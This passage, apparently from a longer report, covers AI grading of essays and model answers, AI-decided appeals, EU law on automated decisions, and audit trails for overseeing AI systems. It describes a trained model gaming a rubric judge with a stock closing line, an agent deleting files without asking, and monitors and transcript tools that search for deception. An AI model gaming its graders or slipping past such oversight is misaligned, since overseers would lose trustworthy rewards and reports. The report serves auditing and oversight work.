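People were already giving second scores to 10% of the essays, or about 75,000. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores. A fault that affects 0.2% of essays hardly changes the average agreement between human and machine, so a team that watches only the average could easily miss it. A rule that sends an essay for human review whenever the two scores are far apart, such as a 0 from the machine and a 6 from the human, would be more likely to catch it.

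An itemized record might also have exposed the fault sooner. A score of 0 could mean that the essay failed every criterion or that the software didn't process it properly. If the system had been required to record a reason for each verdict, missing or irrelevant reasons would have been a warning.

### Can an AI decide appeals against itself?

In the Turkish course, an AI also answered the appeals. The course had 102 students, and the system graded about 850 quizzes and exams in the fall of 2024. Students who disagreed with a grade filled in an online form. A language model then received the question, rubric, student's answer, first evaluation and student's objection, and wrote a response.

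Students filed 185 appeals. The model changed the grade in 137 of them (74%). Aytutuldu and colleagues give the average grades before and after, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Appealed work | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes | 18.7 | 33.6 | +14.8 |
| Midterm exam | 28.3 | 34.0 | +5.7 |
| Final exam | 31.2 | 38.7 | +7.5 |
| All appeals | 21.6 | 34.4 | +12.8 |

Quiz grades probably changed most because a quiz usually had only one question, so one revised judgment could alter most of the grade. The appeals after the final exam included complaints about getting no credit for partly correct answers and about small errors of logic.

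Aytutuldu and colleagues take the changes as a sign of inconsistencies in the first grading. That may be right, but the 74% figure doesn't prove it. The figure would be the same if 74% of the appeals were justified and the model judged every appeal correctly, or if the model gave in to 74% of students regardless of what they wrote. The paper reports no human marking of the appealed answers that could distinguish these two cases.

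A good argument for letting an AI reconsider a grade is that a student's appeal adds information the first grading lacked: where to look. A judge that overlooked a sentence may decide that it meets the criterion once someone points to it, and the student gets an answer without waiting weeks for a person.

The judge may respond to the wrong part of the appeal. If it is shown its first evaluation, it may defend its mistake. If it is given a confident objection, it may abandon a correct verdict, much as the judges studied by Brown and colleagues dropped correct conclusions when a note claimed that an expert disagreed. If it misinterprets the criterion, it will probably do so again. Using a different model would remove only some of these risks, because AI judges often make the same errors.

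A team can measure whether its system gives in too easily:

1. Choose 100 "not met" verdicts that two people have confirmed as correct. Write a confident appeal against each one that contains no valid evidence.
2. Choose 100 "not met" verdicts that two people have confirmed as wrong. Write an appeal for each that quotes the overlooked passage.
3. Submit all 200 and count how many verdicts the system reverses in each group.

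A useful appeals system would reverse most of the wrong verdicts and almost none of the correct ones. If it reversed 90 wrong verdicts and 40 correct ones, students who wrote forceful appeals would gain an unfair advantage over those who accepted their grades.

Even a system that passes this test is better suited to preparing appeals than to deciding them. It can confirm that the student's quote is genuine, show the reviewer the passage next to the criterion, and find other answers with the same problem. For a weekly quiz, a course might let the system make the first decision on an appeal, as long as any student can ask for a person to review that decision and someone checks a sample of the appeals it grants.

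The students in the course did not trust the system as a whole. Of the 49 who answered an end-of-semester survey, 22 found its feedback helpful, but 43 opposed using it again and none expressed confidence in its fairness.

### What EU law requires

Students in the EU may have a legal right to a human decision or an explanation, depending on how the school decided the grade and what consequences the grade has. The two most relevant articles are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

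Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such a decision must provide suitable safeguards.

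A failed graduation exam could well count as a significant effect, while a weekly quiz probably would not. If a teacher reads the work and makes the decision, the article shouldn't apply. Where the right to human intervention applies, neither an appeal decided only by an AI nor a list of verdicts, however detailed, would satisfy it.

For decisions under Article 22, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, explains what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

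The court ruled that a person in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For credit profiling of this kind, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

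The case was not about grading, so how it applies to AI judges is uncertain. A bare list of "met" and "not met" verdicts would probably not be enough, because it doesn't show how the judge reached them. A list with the criteria in plain words, their weights, the quoted passages and the pass mark would come much closer to being enough. It could also show the student that one more "met" would have meant a pass. Handing over the full prompt and the software's logs would not be enough, since few students could understand them.

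Even a well-designed report might not show what was "actually applied". If the final grade also depends on a calibration step that uses essay length, a list of verdicts leaves out part of the procedure. The list could also be incomplete if the judge's stated reason didn't determine its verdict.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for evaluating school exams (Euronews, 2025). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

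Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a person makes the final decision. A list of verdicts with weights and reasons could explain the main elements of a grade. To explain the AI's role, the list would also have to show which verdicts a person had checked and who had decided the final grade.

Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, even though the EU amended the act that year. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on July 27. They postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those for exams, to December 2, 2027. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes that delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) reports that the act's general application date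 of August 2, 2026 did not change.

A school could still argue that no exam-grading system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the act. The right would not apply before then, since it exists only for high-risk systems. A student could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, and that legislators could have postponed the article too. Until a court or regulator settles the question, a school that already keeps itemized records loses little by providing the explanation now.

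### Who appeals for an AI model?

When the graded work comes from an AI model, there is no student to object. During training, the algorithm uses each verdict as soon as the judge returns it, so wrong verdicts affect the model unchallenged. The GDPR protects only people, so any right to appeal has to come from a contract or the rules of the test.

In a public comparison of AI systems, each developer has reason to appeal only the verdicts that hurt its own system. Suppose a model truly satisfies 600 of 1,000 criteria, and the judge wrongly marks 30 criteria as "met" and 30 as "not met". The errors cancel, so the judge reports the correct total of 60%. If the developer successfully appeals 20 of the false "not met" verdicts, the number of wrong verdicts falls from 60 to 40, but the total rises to 62%, two points above the true value.

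The test's organizers can counter this by checking the whole record whenever a developer contests part of it. In the lisinopril example, an appeal over C7 would also expose the unearned credit on C2 and C5, and the total would fall. Texas never lowers a student's score on appeal. That rule makes sense for students who might otherwise be afraid to appeal, but an AI company has no similar claim to keep credit its model didn't earn.

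Organizers could also let rival developers contest favorable verdicts. A rival has a strong incentive to find the invented quote behind C2, and an itemized record makes it easy to find. However, this works only if rivals can see the records, and publishing the graded answers could reveal test questions that the organizers want to reuse. An independent reviewer could argue against the favorable verdicts instead, which would avoid that problem but cost money.

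AI companies could also file many appeals, since a language model can write one against every "not met" verdict for almost nothing. Requiring a genuine quote from the work would rule out many of them. A fee for failed appeals would discourage others but, as in Texas, would favor whoever has more money to risk.

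## Keeping verdicts as an audit trail for overseeing AI systems

Developers often discover a bad reward only after a model has learned from it. If they kept the grading records, they can still work out which verdicts led the model to learn the wrong behavior. The records also form an audit trail that lets someone reconstruct how each grade was produced and test it.

An audit trail also helps after an incident. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, and investigators look up the tests it passed before release. If the judge wrongly marked "asks before deleting files" as met, the developer needs a better judge. If the judge correctly marked it "not met" but the total was still high enough to pass, the developer needs a stricter pass rule. If the rubric didn't mention deletion at all, it needs a new criterion. With only a stored total of 0.85, investigators couldn't tell which of these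 changes to recommend.

### From a reward back to a criterion

A common method for training on rubric totals, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt by giving each one an advantage:

advantage = (answer's total − group's average total) ÷ standard deviation of the group's totals

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers to the lisinopril question. The judge gives all eight the same verdicts on seven of the eight criteria, marking five as met. It marks the remaining criterion, C2, the advice to ask a pharmacist or doctor first, as met in only four answers. Those four score 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the others score 0.625. The average is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is 0.0625, so the advantage is +1 for the four higher-scoring answers and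 −1 for the others.

C2 alone determines which of these answers the model learns to imitate. If the four "met" verdicts are false, the judge's mistake has its full effect on training, even though the totals differ by only one criterion. To trace a reward, the developer must therefore store the training step and the verdicts for the whole group of answers.

Stored rewards can also show when a judge has stopped telling answers apart. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with judges of different sizes. Their 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter "probe" judges matched the reference verdicts slightly better than the 1.7-billion one but produced worse models, with final scores of 0.588 and 0.506 compared with 0.643. In the reward logs, the larger judges' rewards bunched at the end of the scale more often,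 which may explain the lower scores because it left GRPO less difference within each group to learn from.

### Tracing a rise in the total

Suppose a developer trains a health assistant on many versions of the lisinopril question and grades 1,000 answers from before training and 1,000 from after. The average total rises from 52.5% to 58.75%. Because the eight criteria have equal weights, this rise is the average of the changes in their pass rates.

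| Criterion | Met before | Met after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 70% | 71% | +1 |
| C2: ask a pharmacist or doctor first | 40% | 90% | +50 |
| C3: another painkiller | 75% | 74% | −1 |
| C4: stay within the dose | 60% | 61% | +1 |
| C5: warning about the kidneys | 35% | 33% | −2 |
| C6: keep moving | 65% | 66% | +1 |
| C7: an emergency symptom | 55% | 54% | −1 |
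| C8: other medicines or illnesses | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Average total | 52.5% | 58.75% | +6.25 |

The other seven changes are small enough to be due to chance, and they cancel out. C2 accounts for the whole rise, because its increase of 50, averaged over the eight criteria, is 6.25.

The next step is to read the evidence quotes for C2. Many of the new ones are the same closing line, "Ask your doctor or pharmacist if you have any questions." That line is easy to add to any answer, but it doesn't tell the patient to ask before taking ibuprofen. Reviewers check 50 random "met" verdicts on C2 from each batch. All 50 from before training are sound, but 30 of the 50 from after training are based only on the closing line.

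The corrected pass rate for C2 after training is 90% × 20/50, or 36%, which lowers the average total to 52%. With only 50 verdicts checked, the 95% interval for that total is about 50.6% to 53.6%. If the judge's other verdicts are right, the correction eliminates the apparent gain.

Reviewers could instead decide that the closing line satisfies C2. The verdicts would then be correct and the gain would be real under the rubric, but patients would hardly be better off, so the developer should change the criterion. A log of holistic scores would also have shown a rise, but someone would have had to read many answers to find the repeated closing line.

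### When the judge changes too

That trace assumes the same judge graded both batches. If the developer switched judges in between, the rise on C2 could come from the judge, the model or both. Grading both sets of answers with both judges separates the two effects. The results might look like this:

| C2 marked "met" | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from before training | 40% | 70% |
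| Answers from after training | 60% | 90% |

The new judge adds 30 points whichever answers it grades, and training adds 20, but the developer's ordinary log would show only the rise from 40% to 90%.

If the provider has withdrawn the old judge, nobody can fill in the missing 60%. If the developer kept the old answers, it can still regrade them with the new judge and compare 70% with 90%. It can do the same after a change to the rubric. Regrading is often cheap, since Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for all the judging in their training run. The record should keep the old verdicts next to the new ones, because the model learned from the old ones.

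### What an outsider needs to repeat a sample

An outsider who wants to repeat some of the grading needs more than a spreadsheet of verdicts.

| Requirement | What to keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | The work, the prompt and any sources, exactly as the judge received them | A later edit could make a sound verdict look wrong |
| Versions | The exact release of the graded model, judge, rubric, prompt and scoring formula | A provider can change the model behind a general product name |
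| Settings and seed | The judge's settings, and a random seed if the provider accepts one | These reduce variation between runs but may not remove it |
| Original output | The judge's whole reply, including failed calls and retries | A cleaned-up table can hide both |
| Linked hashes | A hash of each record that also covers the previous record's hash | Editing or removing a record breaks the chain |
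| Access rules | A list of who can read, add and delete records, and a log of each action | Records may contain patients' messages or secret test questions |
| Retention | A deletion date and the reason for it | An incident may come long after the test |

A sensible minimum is to keep the records for as long as anyone uses a model that was trained or approved with them. Storage should rarely be an obstacle: Rao and Callison-Burch's run produced roughly 95,000 verdicts, which would take up less than half a gigabyte at 5 kilobytes each. Privacy is a better reason to delete records early, but a developer can still keep the verdict and a note of what it removed.

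The hashes help only if someone outside the company holds a copy, because the developer could otherwise rewrite the whole chain. An outsider could test the records as follows:

1. The developer registers each training run or test before it starts and deposits the latest hash with the outsider every day.
2. The outsider checks that no records are missing. A run of 50 steps with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt should produce 12,800 graded answers.
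3. The outsider draws record numbers at random, after the developer has deposited the hashes.
4. The developer hands over those records, and the outsider checks them against the chain.
5. The outsider reruns the judge on the same inputs and has people decide the same criteria without seeing its verdicts.

The rerun in the last step tests whether the records are genuine. If 5% of verdicts change on the rerun, and about 5% also change whenever the judge grades the same work twice, the records are probably genuine. Only the human decisions test whether the verdicts are right; a false "met" on C5 has as valid a hash as a correct verdict.

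Registering runs in advance matters because a developer could otherwise run a test five times and log only the best result. Even with registration, the developer still chooses which tests to run and can leave unregistered runs out of the log.

Xie and colleagues note that proprietary judges are hard to reproduce exactly because access depends on the provider keeping a fixed version available. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because the developer can archive the model itself. Some providers of closed models also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so the log can't contain all the text the judge produced.

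### A human audit of 600 verdicts

Few studies have people check the verdicts behind rubric-based training. Xie and colleagues had human annotators check 100 answers against six criteria each. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the 600 decisions, weighted by the importance of the criteria. They also agreed with it on which answer was better in 96% of 50 pairs. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities, such as completeness, specificity and clarity.

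The audit's 90.9% can't serve as an accuracy figure for the rewards. The audit checked GPT-4o's labels on a benchmark of general questions, but the rewards came from a different judge on science questions. That judge was a probe, a small classifier that the researchers trained to imitate GPT-4o. It reads a language model's internal state and estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. On a set of science answers, it scored 0.835 against GPT-4o's labels on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.741 on answers from models it had not seen.

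The audited answers may also have been unusually easy to grade, because for each benchmark question the researchers had a model write four answers, including one meant to earn full marks and one meant to score very low. The annotators belonged to the research team. Xie and colleagues present the audit as a reliability check, not as a replacement for a larger human evaluation.

In a separate blind comparison, people preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 72 of 100 cases. This is good evidence that training helped, but a model can improve overall even if many of the verdicts it learned from were wrong.

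The probe also leaves little to audit, because its log, like that of a typed decision model such as Jev, contains only probabilities. It used 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 hours for a judge that wrote out its verdicts, and its rewards produced the better model. A developer who uses a judge that logs only probabilities could send a random sample of the answers it scored to people, or to a slower judge that cites evidence. The sample should cover the beginning, middle and end of training, because the model's answers change as it learns what the judge rewards.

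### Tools that link judgments to transcripts

When AI agents work for hours, the graded work is a transcript of messages, commands and results, which can run to hundreds of pages. Several tools let a reviewer jump from a judgment to the part of the transcript behind it:

- Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one model test another in simulated conversations. A judge then scores each transcript on a list of behaviors and cites passages that the reviewer can open.
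- Docent, from the research organization Transluce, lets a user describe a behavior in ordinary words. A model searches a collection of transcripts and returns matches with links to the relevant passages.
- Inspect Scout works with logs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. It runs a question or a word search over many transcripts and stores each answer, with references to the messages that support it.

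These links save the most time when the verdict is that something happened, because the reviewer can go straight to the passage and read it in context. A verdict that an agent did nothing wrong may have no passage to link to. A team that searches 10,000 transcripts for deception and finds it in 12 still has to read some of the other 9,988 before it can say that deception is rare.

People can read only a small share of AI agents' work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of that work each week for additional automated review and escalates about 50 of the most serious to people, or one in 2,000. Reviewers could test that filter by also reading a random sample of the transcripts it doesn't escalate. Even if none of 300 sampled transcripts needed a person's attention, by the rule of three up to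 about 1,000 a week still could.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The index is a useful test of an audit trail because its ratings resemble criterion-level verdicts. An AI judge reads evidence about a task and assigns it a level on a written scale.

The scale comes from the research organization Epoch AI and runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, including 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels.

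| What Anthropic published | What checking it requires |
|---|---|
| Claude "leads" (AL4) 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February | The rating of each task and the method for combining them |
| More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none at AL5 | The same |
| The tasks came from internal work records | A list of the sources, to see which kinds of work are missing |
| A separate Claude judge assigned the levels | Human ratings of the same tasks |

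Most of this requires internal documents, so the public can examine the method but can't repeat the grading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

The results are sensitive to how the judge separates AL3 from AL4. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The published figures put about 64% of the work at AL3 and 26% at AL4. If the judge rated one in ten true AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other errors, the real share at AL4 would be about 19%. If the judge was too strict and rated some true AL4 tasks as AL3, the real share would be higher than published. The February figure may also be less reliable because a list of tasks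 drawn from July could omit work that people did in February but had since stopped doing.

Someone with inside access could test the index with fairly little work. If people rated 300 random tasks from the underlying records without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the AL4 share to within about 5 percentage points. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan that could allow this. The company intends to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', and have them monitor metrics such as these. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic also believes other companies could repeat the process with their own data and third-party validation.

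### What outsiders have been able to see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the section relied substantially on nonpublic evidence.

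A larger assessment followed in November, for which METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how much work Claude leads, so its findings don't confirm the 26%. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It treated informal staff polls, in which some employees said they worked up to 12 times faster, as very weak evidence.

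METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR could make this comparison only because it had access to the nonpublic material.

Readers of METR's own report face a similar problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could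 help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

That is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy lets the company control what the public can verify. As a partial remedy, METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anyone who audits grading records under similar limits should insist on the same right. Even access to the evidence doesn't settle every question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

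### Whether the EU AI Act requires such records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the provider and the user monitor how the system works. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

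These duties cover an AI judge that grades students' exams, but they are among those postponed to December 2, 2027. Once they apply, the provider and the school must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 12 sets detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't explicitly require a verdict, quote and explanation for each criterion. An itemized record is still a safer way to comply, because a log of when the software ran would hardly let anyone trace a wrong grade, but a less detailed log could also comply. For Article 14, a measured catch rate would be better evidence of effective oversight than an "override" button, because reviewers can override only the errors they notice.

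An AI judge that grades another model during training usually falls outside both articles. Grading models is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The judge's grading records may still matter if the finished product is high-risk, such as a system for screening job applicants. The product's provider must prepare technical documentation that includes test logs and signed test reports, and keep it for ten years after the product goes on the market. Grading records from those tests could well count as test logs, though the act doesn't mention AI judges or specify how detailed the logs must be.

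A separate part of the act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. A developer could satisfy the wording with a summary of its results. Unless a regulator asks for more, the developer can keep the verdicts that shaped the model private or discard them.
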